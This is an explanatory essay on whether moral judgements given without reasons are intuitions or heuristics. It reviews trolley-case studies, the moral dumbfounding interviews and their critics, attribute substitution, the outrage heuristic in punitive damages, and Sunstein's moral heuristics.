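# Moral judgements given without reasons: whether they are intuitions or heuristics, and how far to trust them

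## What is a moral intuition, and what is a heuristic?

A moral intuition is a judgement that an act, person or outcome is right, wrong, good, bad or permissible, made without consciously inferring it from premises. A heuristic is a procedure that reaches an answer using only part of the relevant information. Several psychologists and philosophers hold that moral intuitions come from heuristics. This claim bears on how far to trust a bare verdict, which is a moral verdict without stated reasons. People often give bare verdicts, and AI systems sometimes do too.

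The usual illustration is a pair of cases that philosophers have debated for decades. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, so again one person dies and five live. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put versions of the two cases to visitors to a Harvard website. They counted only each person's answer to the first case they saw, so that earlier answers could not influence the results. Of the respondents, 89% judged it permissible to turn the trolley and 11% judged it permissible to push the man. The gap appeared in every demographic group large enough to test, though all the respondents read English and most lived in the United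 States.

Hauser and his co-authors studied 597 people who accepted turning the train but rejected pushing the man, and then tried to justify the contrast. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or that added something to the story, for instance that a man's body cannot stop a train. Of the remaining 330 people, 70% did not give any factual difference between the cases as the reason for their verdicts, though any real difference would have counted. Some wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others defended turning the train by the number of lives saved and refused to push because killing is wrong, but did not explain why the numbers mattered in one case and the rule in the other.

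Of the usable answers, 30% passed, as did 41% of those from people who had read some moral philosophy. Allman and Woodward (2008) therefore go too far when they write, in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, that almost no one can give a reasoned justification for this pair of verdicts. The discarded answers add some doubt, because a respondent who wrote that a body cannot stop a train may have been making up an excuse or honestly reporting what moved her.

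Philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least three differences that could explain the contrast. The man on the bridge dies as the means of saving the five, while the man on the side track dies as a side effect. Pushing creates a new threat, while turning the train redirects an old one. Pushing also involves physical contact. The first difference is central to the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone for a greater good may be permissible if the harm is foreseen but is not the means to that good. To isolate this difference, Hauser and colleagues wrote two further cases in which the agent only throws a switch. They found that 56% of people accepted the act when hitting the one man was the means of saving the five, and 72% accepted it when hitting him was a side effect. That gap of 16 percentage points is far smaller than the 78 points between switch and footbridge,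 so the distinction probably explains only part of the original contrast.

### What the word "intuition" covers

Psychologists mostly use the definition from Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), in which a moral intuition is "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". The judgement comes with a feeling of good or bad, liking or disliking, and the person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms information about people in order to reach a moral judgement. He counts both intuition and reasoning as kinds of cognition, so he is not contrasting emotion with thought. His definition of intuition leaves open whether the person notices no steps because there were none or because they were unconscious.

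Philosophers define intuition in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) sets out the main definitions and the objections to each. In the one closest to Haidt's, an intuition is a belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from another belief. This definition is too broad, because it also covers the beliefs people form when they see a cup on the table or remember yesterday's breakfast. It is also too narrow, because people can have an intuition that they do not believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. Similarly, pushing the man may still seem wrong to someone who has been convinced by argument that it is right.

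Other philosophers therefore identify the intuition with the seeming. Michael Huemer defines an intuition as a state in which a claim seems true to a person as a result of thinking about it, rather than through inference from other beliefs, perception, memory or introspection. On this definition, the footbridge reaction can still be an intuition in someone who rejects it, because a claim can seem true to a person who believes it is false. Timothy Williamson objects that he finds no such state when he examines his own mind, only a conscious inclination to believe.

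Robert Audi gives a third definition, on which an intuition is a state that a person forms on the basis of adequately understanding a self-evident claim, without inferring the claim from a theory or from other beliefs. A claim is self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and if a belief based on that understanding is knowledge. W. D. Ross thought the principle that keeping a promise is right, other things being equal, was self-evident, and that a person who is mature and attentive enough can find it as evident as a mathematical axiom. Self-evident claims need not be obvious, and people who understand them can still deny them. Henry Sidgwick accepted only very general claims as self-evident, such as that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

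The choice among these definitions affects whether verdicts on trolley cases count as moral intuitions. Kauppinen (2012), in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, notes that most philosophers in the self-evidence tradition deny that a verdict on a particular case can be self-evident. On their account, the footbridge verdict may not be a moral intuition, although it is the textbook example.

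Kauppinen argues more broadly that psychologists and philosophers often use "intuition" for different mental states. Psychologists identify intuitions by how they arise, typically as beliefs produced by automatic, unconscious processing. Philosophers identify them mainly by their role in justification, as starting points that need no further proof, or that at least have some credibility before anyone has argued for them. John Rawls's "considered judgments" are intuitions in the philosophers' sense. He required only that a person hold them on reflection, however they arose.

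The two uses differ most visibly over speed. When philosophers call an intuition immediate, they mean that its justification does not depend on a further belief, not that it is quick. Understanding a principle or thinking through an imagined case can take time and effort, and in Audi's phrase an intuition can be a conclusion of reflection though not a conclusion of inference. A survey cannot easily distinguish quick reactions from considered judgements. Someone who clicks "not permissible" on a website may be reporting a flash of distaste or the result of long thought, and the percentages for the switch and footbridge cases include both. Haidt's, Huemer's and Audi's definitions all exclude conscious inference, and that is the most useful sense of the word for comparing the two literatures.

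### Fast and slow processing

The psychologists' usage rests on a distinction between two kinds of mental processing. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) calls them System 1 and System 2, labels he takes from Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is fast, automatic, effortless, associative and hard to control. System 2 is slower, takes deliberate effort, proceeds one step at a time and can follow rules.

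Kahneman illustrates the relation between them with a puzzle by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the ball's price, nearly everybody thinks first of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Half of a group of 93 Princeton students got it wrong, as did 56% of 293 University of Michigan students. The students who got it wrong could all have done the sum, but they accepted the number that came to mind without checking it.

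In Kahneman's account, System 1 supplies only impressions, which become judgements when System 2 endorses them, often with little scrutiny. He calls a judgement intuitive when it directly reflects an impression that deliberate thought has not modified. He treats the difference between the two kinds of processing as a matter of degree. Some thoughts come to mind more readily than others, and practice can change how readily they do, which is why a chess master sees a position differently from a novice.

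Fast processing varies in quality. Kauppinen points out that a fluent speaker understands an ordinary sentence instantly and correctly, through unconscious processing that she cannot control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* notes that people do much simple arithmetic unconsciously but still rationally. Knowing that a verdict came quickly and automatically therefore doesn't show whether it is reliable, because the hasty wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and the chess master's grasp of a position both come that way.

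### Two senses of "heuristic"

In everyday terms, a heuristic is a mental shortcut. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to know which of several similar objects is heaviest and assumes it is the largest. The guess saves time and is usually right, but it fails predictably when a smaller object is denser. Two research traditions have given the word a narrower meaning.

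According to Kahneman, a person uses a heuristic when she judges a difficult attribute by substituting one that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. The attribute she was asked about, such as an object's weight, is the target attribute, and the one she judges in its place, such as the object's size, is the heuristic attribute. In a moral case, the target attribute would be wrongness, and the heuristic attribute might be how bad the act feels.

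The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators use "heuristic" to mean a simple rule for making a decision from a few cues and stopping the search for information early. They call such rules "fast and frugal" and hold that, in the right environment, these rules can be accurate because they leave out information.

In attribute substitution, a person answers an easier question than the one she was asked. This seems to be a mistake in procedure, even if her answer happens to be right. A fast-and-frugal rule is defined by how little information it uses, and using one counts less against a judgement, because a person may have chosen the rule deliberately and chosen well. So a heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense can be entirely conscious, and a verdict that a person consciously derives from a rule is not an intuition.

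### Three questions about a bare verdict

When someone calls an act wrong without giving a reason, it is easy to infer too much about how they reached that judgement. Three questions about such judgements need separate answers.

Whether a judge stated any reasons depends only on what she said. She may have had reasons and left them out because of tact, haste or a duty of confidentiality.

Someone who gives no reasons for a moral judgement may still be able to state them if asked. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found that this ability depends on the principle at issue. They had people judge pairs of scenarios that differed in one respect, then asked them to justify their own pattern of answers. When people had judged a harmful act worse than an equally harmful omission, 81% of their justifications could account for the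 pattern. The figure was 60% for harm with and without physical contact, and 32% for harm as a means and harm as a side effect. In 22% of the justifications for this last type of pair, people said they were unsure how to explain themselves. Even a good justification does not prove that the person consciously used the principle when making the judgement. As Cushman and colleagues acknowledge, people may have constructed the justification when asked.

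Whether someone can give reasons for a moral judgement is poor evidence of whether they reached it by a short cut. A person who can't explain their verdict may still have taken in everything that matters, as a practised chess player does. Someone who gives reasons fluently may be reciting a crude rule.

The table lists four cases. Its last column shows whether each verdict is a moral intuition, which depends on whether the judge consciously inferred it.

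| Case | Reasons stated? | Could the judge state them? | Short cut? | Moral intuition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member of a hospital ethics committee works through the arguments, votes against a proposal and declines to explain | No | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| A doctor refuses a risky request by applying "do no harm" as a rule of thumb, without weighing the case further | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No |
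| A person who considers the claim that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong finds it evident | No | Perhaps nothing beyond the claim itself | Perhaps not | Yes |
| A person rejects pushing the man off the footbridge | Seldom, unless someone asks | Some can: 30% of usable answers in Hauser and colleagues | Disputed | Yes, on Haidt's definition |

The committee member gives a verdict without reasons, which is not an intuition and, as far as anyone can tell, does not come from a heuristic. The doctor has no intuition but knowingly applies a heuristic, "Do no harm." The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that this moral rule might work as a heuristic, right most of the time but wrong in some emergencies.

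The torture example from the Stanford Encyclopedia is harder to classify. If Audi is right about self-evidence, a person can accept the claim simply because she understands it, without substituting another property for wrongness or ignoring relevant information. But not everyone who accepts the claim need do so this way. One person may grasp it as Ross thought people grasp moral axioms, while another recoils at the word "torture" and thinks no further. Both would say the claim is just obvious, so their words alone will not show whether a heuristic was involved.

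There are at least three rival accounts of the footbridge verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong, Young and Cushman proposed in 2010 that moral intuitions come from an affect heuristic. An online *Glossary* of moral psychology gives the rule in their words: if thinking about an act makes you feel bad, judge that it is morally wrong. This is attribute substitution, because the feeling stands in for the wrongness. Hauser and colleagues argue instead that people unconsciously appraise who caused what and with which intention, much as a speaker follows rules of grammar she could not write down. They allow that emotion may also play a part. Allman and Woodward trace moral intuitions to the emotional and social skills that people train over years of dealing with one another. On all three accounts, the verdict appears suddenly, feels bad and comes with no awareness of steps, so it fits Haidt's definition of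 an intuition, but only the affect heuristic involves attribute substitution.

Part of the disagreement is moral rather than psychological. We can use a scale to check whether the largest object is the heaviest, but no instrument measures wrongness, and anyone who says that a judge used only part of the relevant information is already taking a view of what is relevant. If people reject pushing the man because he would die as a means, a philosopher who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will say that they have answered an easier question instead of the real one. A defender of the doctrine of double effect will say that they answered the question they were asked, because being used as a means is part of what makes the act wrong. This is less of a problem for the affect heuristic, since few people think that an act is wrong simply because it feels bad to imagine. But Kauppinen argues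 that some emotions, those people have after sympathising impartially with everyone affected, are how an act appears wrong.

"Intuitions are heuristics" is therefore a claim about how intuitions arise, and it needs causal evidence because the definitions alone don't make it true. It could be true of the footbridge verdict but not of the principle about torture. To test it, researchers can vary the candidate causes one at a time. They can change how a case makes people feel while keeping its facts the same, or change what the agent intends while keeping the feeling the same, and see which change affects the verdict.

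## Do people have reasons they cannot state?

Many people who rejected pushing the man off the footbridge could not say what made it worse than turning the trolley. Such a person may have no reason, only a reaction. A feature of the case may have shaped her verdict without her knowing. Or she may know her reason but keep it to herself, because it embarrasses her or because she thinks the questioner has ruled it out. In any of these three states, she might say "I don't know, it's just wrong." A person in the fourth state may readily give a reason, but one she made up when asked and that played no part in her verdict. The table lists the four states and the evidence that would reveal each one.

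| State | Typical answer to "why?" | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "I can't explain it" | She accepts facts and principles that would clear the act, and still condemns it |
| Inaccessible reason | "I'm not sure", or a reason that does not fit her verdicts | Her verdict changes when one feature of the case changes, and she cannot name that feature |
| Accessible reason left unstated | Silence, or "I can't explain it" | She gives the reason once the social pressure is gone |
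| Invented reason | A fluent explanation | The explanation relies on facts missing from the case, or defends a view she did not express |

### The dumbfounding interviews

Moral dumbfounding is keeping a moral verdict while admitting that one can give no reason for it. The idea comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which reports interviews with 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. In the best-known story from the interviews, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during a college vacation, decide one night to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. In a second story, a vegetarian laboratory assistant takes home a piece of a human cadaver and eats it.

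The researchers compared these stories with a standard dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. They also invited participants to do two tasks that raised no moral question. One was to drink juice after the researchers had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and the other was to sign a piece of paper selling their soul.

When a participant condemned Julie and Mark, the interviewer played devil's advocate. He pointed out that nobody came to harm, and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. If the participant mentioned inbreeding, he replied that the siblings had used two forms of contraception. Of the 31 participants, 20% said at the start that what the siblings did was OK, and 32% said so by the end, so only three or four people changed their minds. Many of the others dropped one argument after another, frowned, looked confused and finally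 said that they could not explain it but knew it was wrong. The interviewer took the same approach in the cockroach task, and considered people dumbfounded if they still refused the juice after hearing that it was safe.

In an interview with The Believer (2005), Haidt said that some participants were puzzled and flustered, while others calmly said that the act was just wrong. Scott Murphy, the student who ran the experiment, called this second group "comfortably dumbfounded". Haidt concluded that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes.

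The interviews show that people can lose an argument and still hold to their judgement, but it is much less clear that they had no reasons for it. The 68% who still condemned the siblings at the end include anyone who found the interviewer unconvincing, and the procedure did not distinguish people who had no reason from people who had stopped defending the reason they had.

### Reasons that participants held back

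Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate four of its assurances from 0 (not believable at all) to 100 (completely believable). On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 37 to the claim that the siblings would never have sex again, 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them.

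Someone who thinks that incest damages families has a reason to condemn Julie and Mark, and she still has it if the interviewer insists that nobody came to harm and she does not believe him. But she may not mention it again, because she would seem stubborn or inattentive. To test this, Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. These students could choose reasons about harm from a printed list and add their own. They could also choose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. The interviewer then told them it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur.

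None of the 21 students who heard this argument changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they listed fell from about 2 to 0.3, and 15 chose the "just feel it's wrong" statement at some point. By the signs used in the original interviews, most were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had also given reasons that the interviewer's argument did not rebut, for example that the siblings could have hurt each other or that incest breaks a moral rule, and 13 of those 17 still said they had no strong reason.

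At the end, the interviewer questioned the students who had withdrawn their reasons about harm while still expecting harm. All agreed that they should not have withdrawn them. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible, but six could not explain what they had done.

This is good evidence that people can have an accessible reason, leave it unstated and appear to have none. It is weaker evidence that expecting harm led the students to their verdicts. The printed list may have suggested reasons that some of them would not have thought of. Royzman and colleagues also cite work by Kurt Gray and others suggesting that people quickly and automatically assume that a wrong act does harm. A student could therefore condemn the siblings first, then come to believe that they would suffer, and sincerely give that belief as her reason.

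Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, pointed out that someone can believe every word of the story and still have a reason to condemn the act. We blame a drunk driver who gets home safely because he could have killed someone. Julie and Mark likewise did not know that all would go well. In three studies covering six stories about taboo acts, paid online participants who thought harm had been more likely also judged the act more wrong.

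Those correlations do not show that perceived risk caused the verdicts. In the researchers' data, disgust correlated with wrongness more strongly than perceived risk did in five of the six stories where they measured both. They therefore ran an experiment with 636 people. Some read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as failed contraception, while others read about three irrelevant ways events could have differed, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Julie and Mark were first cousins in this version. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had read about the possible harms gave the cousins' story an average wrongness rating of 5.04, and the others gave it 4.57. For the story about eating human flesh, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11.

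The experiment shows that people's verdicts respond at least slightly to risk when someone draws their attention to it. But people who were not prompted already judged the acts fairly wrong. Stanley and colleagues also never asked participants for their reasons, so their results cannot show how many had risk in mind and failed to mention it.

### How common is dumbfounding?

To find people who really lacked a reason, Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students three surveys over a semester. On the first, 68% condemned Julie and Mark. Four weeks later, the students said whether they believed the story's assurances about harm. They also said whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt, or is wrong in itself. Only 14 of the 53 both believed the siblings' act was harmless and thought such acts are wrong only if they do harm. These students had no apparent reason to condemn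 the siblings, and only four of them had done so.

Royzman and colleagues interviewed all four. One woman withdrew her verdict and another gave up her principle. One man said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The other man admitted his answers were inconsistent but did not change any of them. The researchers counted only him as dumbfounded, 1 of 53 participants, or about 2%.

This is the best method described so far for detecting the absence of a reason, but it probably undercounts such cases. The two women had condemned an act that was not wrong by their own stated beliefs and principles, and they resolved the conflict only after an interviewer drew attention to their answers. The method also counts anyone who called norm-breaking wrong in itself as having a reason for her verdict, but agreeing with a general statement four weeks later does not show that it guided her earlier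 judgement.

*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reported much higher rates. McHugh and colleagues noted that the original report had not identified a specific measure of dumbfounding and that nobody had directly replicated it. They therefore tested two measures: people's admissions that they had no reasons, and their use of unsupported declarations such as "it's just wrong" as a justification. In two of their studies, the rates of dumbfounding were 20% and 16%, or 32% and 24% when they also counted unsupported declarations in written answers. Rates also differed between interviews and computer tasks. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later study of non-Western samples, treated both kinds of answer as signs of dumbfounding.

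When people say they have no reason for a moral judgement, that is direct evidence of what they can or will say at that moment. It doesn't show whether they have no reason, have one they cannot access, or are withholding one. Royzman and colleagues' interviews show that people sometimes say they have no reason when they have reasons they could have given.

It is unclear whether an unsupported declaration, such as "incest is fundamentally wrong", is a reason. Royzman and colleagues take it to be a short statement of a moral rule. In their interviews, six students began with such declarations, and when prompted, all six expanded them into an appeal to a rule or code of conduct. In the later surveys, students who made such declarations were also more likely to hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself.

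The dispute is partly about how much further justification a reason needs. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because incest is wrong has named the principle she is applying, but has not said why anyone should accept it. Cushman and colleagues similarly argue that the participants' verdicts in the original interviews required no principle more complex than "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex", and that being unable to defend a principle is different from being unaware of it. When Royzman and colleagues asked the students who thought norm-breaking wrong in itself for a deeper justification, the most common answer, at 71%, was that it has wider bad consequences. But almost everyone will eventually be dumbfounded if each reason they give must be supported by another.

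The original interviewers also ruled out disgust as a reason. Yet, as Royzman and colleagues note, a questionnaire that Haidt later helped to develop includes the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Someone who agrees with this has a principle, though perhaps a bad one, for condemning Julie and Mark. Similarly, someone who refuses the cockroach juice because drinking it would be unpleasant has an ordinary reason, even if she knows the juice is safe.

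The rates of 2% and 32% therefore measure different things. Some people probably condemn acts without any reason they would endorse, but the original figure of 68% is far too high.

### Principles that people follow but cannot name

To detect an inaccessible reason, researchers first need to know what affects a person's verdicts. Cushman and colleagues used their paired scenarios to establish this before judging whether people's explanations were adequate. Their 332 participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). There were 18 pairs, six for each of three principles:

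- Under the action principle, causing harm by acting is worse than causing equivalent harm by omission.
- Under the intention principle, harm as a means to a goal is worse than equivalent harm that the agent foresees as a side effect.
- Under the contact principle, causing harm through physical contact is worse than causing equivalent harm without it.

In one set of cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow the boxcar. Jeff could pull a lever to prevent the man from falling, but lets him fall. Frank pushes the man off. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, with Frank the contact principle, and with Dennis the intention principle.

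The average ratings followed the principles in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17, although in most pairs it was less than one point. The researchers asked people to justify only the judgements that followed a principle. They showed the two texts side by side, with a reminder of which act the person had judged more permissible. This made the test easier, because the relevant difference was on the screen. The table shows how they classified the 526 usable answers. The categories overlap, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

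| Principle | Could account for the verdicts | Gave a principle that did not fit | Unsure how to justify them | Denied any moral difference | Claimed an error or added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 6% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Contact | 60% | 10% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
| Intention | 32% | 16% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

Of the adequate answers, 95% relied on the principle that the pair of cases tested. The intention principle gives the clearest evidence that people have reasons they cannot state. As a group, people judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, but most could not identify this difference, and some denied that the two cases differed morally.

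The contact principle seems to work differently. People were rarely unsure how to explain these verdicts, but they often rejected the explanation afterwards. One participant decided that pulling a line had only seemed more passive than pushing a man. It would be strange to reason consciously from a principle and then reject it minutes later. Cushman and colleagues think it more likely that people judged by intuition and then worked out the principle by comparing the cases. The same may be true of the action principle, so their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

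Some principles are easier to state than others, and this difference remained when the researchers accounted for how strongly each principle affects verdicts. Cushman and colleagues speculate that physical contact is easier to notice than the difference between a means and a side effect. A reader can see at once that Frank touches the man and Evan does not, but to see how Evan differs from Dennis, she has to work out what role the man's death plays in each plan. Everyday language may also help people state the action principle, since most people already distinguish between killing someone and letting someone die.

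Cushman and Young (2011) propose that all three distinctions first affect non-moral judgements about who caused a harm and whether they intended it, and that moral judgements then draw on these. If so, a person need not apply any rule about means and side effects. Evan may strike her as having intended the man's death more than Dennis did, and she could report that impression without knowing which detail of the story produced it. This idea resembles Hauser and colleagues' comparison with unconscious rules of grammar.

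Finding the hidden cause of a verdict does not show that the cause was a good reason for it. A defender of the doctrine of double effect could welcome the evidence about the intention principle, because it suggests that people respond to something morally important before they can describe it. The contact principle looks less like a good reason, because people who noticed its influence on their verdicts often decided that it should not have mattered.

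### Reasons invented on request

Some of Cushman and colleagues' participants explained their verdicts by saying they had clicked the wrong button, or by assuming something the story ruled out, such as that the harm would not really happen. Any one of these answers could be honest, since people do make mistakes and some do not accept what a story tells them. But if all of them were honest, they should have been about equally common whichever principle a pair tested, because the researchers built all the scenarios in the same way and used some of them in more than one kind of pair. People gave these explanations for 5% of the action pairs they had judged, but for 9% of the intention pairs and 9% of the contact pairs.

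Cushman and colleagues conclude that some people invented an explanation because they could not justify their verdicts. If people honestly gave such explanations 5% of the time for every pair, a little under half of those given for the intention and contact pairs were invented. The comparison cannot show which ones, so a participant who claims to have clicked the wrong button may be telling the truth.

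Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, studied invented reasons more directly, using choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has secretly replaced one's choice with another. The researchers reversed some of the answers people had just given on a survey of moral opinions, then asked them to explain their answers. Some people defended moral positions they had not taken.

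In such a case, the reason a person gives cannot be what led to her original answer, since it supports the opposite one. She may be sincere, and her argument may even be good. People can evidently produce reasons by looking at what they seem to have said and asking what would support it. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence of how someone reached a verdict, even if she believes it.

The altered survey does not show that the original answers had no reasons behind them. Many moral questions have considerations on both sides, and someone who sees the force of both may be able to argue either way. She may also trust the written form over her memory of what she marked. The study also does not show how often people invent reasons in ordinary conversation, where nobody has tampered with their answers. A reason someone constructs afterwards can still match the real cause of her verdict.

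## Do moral intuitions answer an easier question?

What people say about their moral verdicts is poor evidence of how they reached them, so the claim that moral intuitions come from heuristics needs other evidence. The most developed version of the claim relies on attribute substitution. Psychologists first worked out this idea for questions whose answers they could check. They and others later applied it to punishment and then to wrongness itself, where answers are much harder to check.

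### How attribute substitution works

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) set out attribute substitution as a general model of how people use heuristics. Someone who has not seen the statistics may be asked whether more people die by suicide or by murder. She cannot directly assess the target attribute, the number of deaths, but the question brings examples to mind, and she can tell at once which kind comes more easily. That ease is the heuristic attribute, and she reports it as though it were an estimate of the deaths.

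She could still correct herself, for instance by remembering that newspapers cover murders more than suicides. Substitution affects her answer only if she doesn't correct it, but people often accept the first answer that comes to mind, as they do with the bat-and-ball puzzle.

Because the person does not notice the swap, researchers cannot detect it by asking her. In *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, Rachlinski (2008) describes an indirect method that Amos Tversky and Kahneman found. They gave people a list of names, some of them famous, with about as many men as women. Then they took the list away and asked whether it had held more men or more women. People tended to choose whichever sex had more celebrities on the list. Famous names are easier to recall, so people had apparently judged the number of names by how easily they remembered them.

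The inference is strong because the researchers could count the names. They kept the proportion of men and women the same, changed only how memorable each group was, and found that the answers varied with memorability.

Sometimes logic alone shows the error. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. Most people judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People seem to have judged probability by how well Linda resembled each description. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that even though he knew the right answer, he still felt that she couldn't just be a bank teller.

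### From outrage to dollars

Kahneman later studied how people set punitive damages, a judgement with a moral side. A civil court orders a defendant to pay these on top of compensation, to punish and deter. Juries can differ greatly over the amount. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two identical cases against the car maker BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

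In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave personal-injury cases to people eligible for jury service. They asked how outrageous the defendant's conduct was, how severe a punishment it deserved and how many dollars the defendant should pay. People largely agreed about outrage and the severity of punishment, but their dollar awards were erratic. Even when the researchers formed "synthetic juries" by randomly grouping individual answers into sets of twelve, the awards remained much less predictable than the ratings.

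Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade describe the same research for lawyers in *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*. They report that ratings of outrage and punishment on a scale from 0 to 6 were similar across race, age, education, wealth and gender. Exxon Corporation paid for the experiment, though the article states that the company is not responsible for the conclusions.

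The researchers propose that a juror first feels some degree of outrage at the defendant's conduct, which largely determines how severe she thinks the punishment should be. Jurors mostly agree up to this point. Each juror must then convert that severity into dollars. A 6 on a scale from 0 to 6 means roughly the same to everyone because the scale has a top, but a dollar scale has none, so two equally outraged jurors might write $200,000 and $20 million. The awards also depended strongly on how badly the plaintiff was hurt and how large the firm was.

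Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, extend this explanation to surveys that ask people to put a dollar value on public issues. The answers correlate highly with other measures of how much people like or dislike something, but respond little to how much of it is at stake. They also vary far more than other measures of the same attitude. People asked for a dollar value seem to report how strongly they feel instead.

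Real jurors talk to one another, and Kahneman and colleagues tested the effect of this with over 500 mock juries, involving more than 3,000 people. Deliberation made large awards much larger and small awards smaller still, rather than bringing them closer to a common standard. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of the 2002 book, lists among the book's main findings that both the size and the variability of awards increase when jurors decide as a group.

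Kahneman and Sunstein eventually called the first stage the "outrage heuristic". Agreement between outrage and punishment does not by itself show that people substitute one for the other, because many people believe that a punishment should fit the outrageousness of the act. The more informative experiments held the outrage constant and varied something else that might matter to punishment.

In one study, Sunstein, Kahneman and a colleague varied how likely a wrongdoer was to be caught. Economists who want penalties to deter would raise them when detection is rare. If only half of injured people receive compensation, for example, those who sue should receive a punitive award that brings their total to twice the damage. The probability of detection did not affect the punitive awards people chose, even when the researchers drew their attention to it.

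Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov found something similar in 1993, using cases about harm from vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, a higher penalty would push the company to make a safer product. In another, it would push the company to stop making the product, which would leave less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both.

We would expect these results if people punish in proportion to outrage, since the conduct was equally outrageous in each version. We would also expect them if people think that punishment should depend only on what the defendant did. *Outrage heuristic*, Sunstein's retrospective on the research, describes people as intuitive retributivists and calls their errors serious "from the utilitarian point of view". Someone who learns that she miscounted the names on a list will accept the correction, but when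 Sunstein and his collaborators asked people directly whether officials should adjust penalties for the chance of detection, strong majorities said no.

The punitive-damages research also cannot show how people decide that an act is wrong, because people who find a company's conduct outrageous have already condemned it. The experiments give good evidence that people are bad at converting a shared moral reaction into a sum of money, and weaker evidence that they use the reaction in place of a judgement about the right punishment.

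### Sunstein's moral heuristics

In 2005, Sunstein extended the idea to morality in general. He argued that much of everyday morality consists of simple rules that usually give good results, but that people still apply these rules when the reasons for them are absent. Someone unsure what morality requires may ask whether the new case resembles a familiar one, or what a trusted authority thinks. Sunstein gives the comic example of a law student who cannot analyse a constitutional question, so asks what Justice Antonin Scalia thinks and then either follows him or does the opposite.

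One of his serious examples concerns betrayal. In experiments that Koehler and Gershoff published in 2003, people chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of Car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of Car B had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds preferred Car A, even though it was more dangerous. When the choice was simply between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people chose 1.01%, so they had not misunderstood the numbers.

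Sunstein's explanation is that people follow a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust. The rule makes sense for a babysitter who neglects a child or a security guard who steals from his employer. An airbag that kills the person it was meant to protect resembles these cases, but it is a piece of equipment and has not betrayed anyone. Someone who follows the rule and avoids such an airbag nearly doubles her chance of dying.

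This example comes closest to the tests with names and with Linda, since few people would defend a choice that makes them more likely to die. Sunstein acknowledges, though, that the choice may reflect a taste rather than a moral judgement, because people choosing their own cars may dislike one way of dying more than another. He suggests repeating the experiment with safety devices that people buy for friends or relatives, and expects much the same result.

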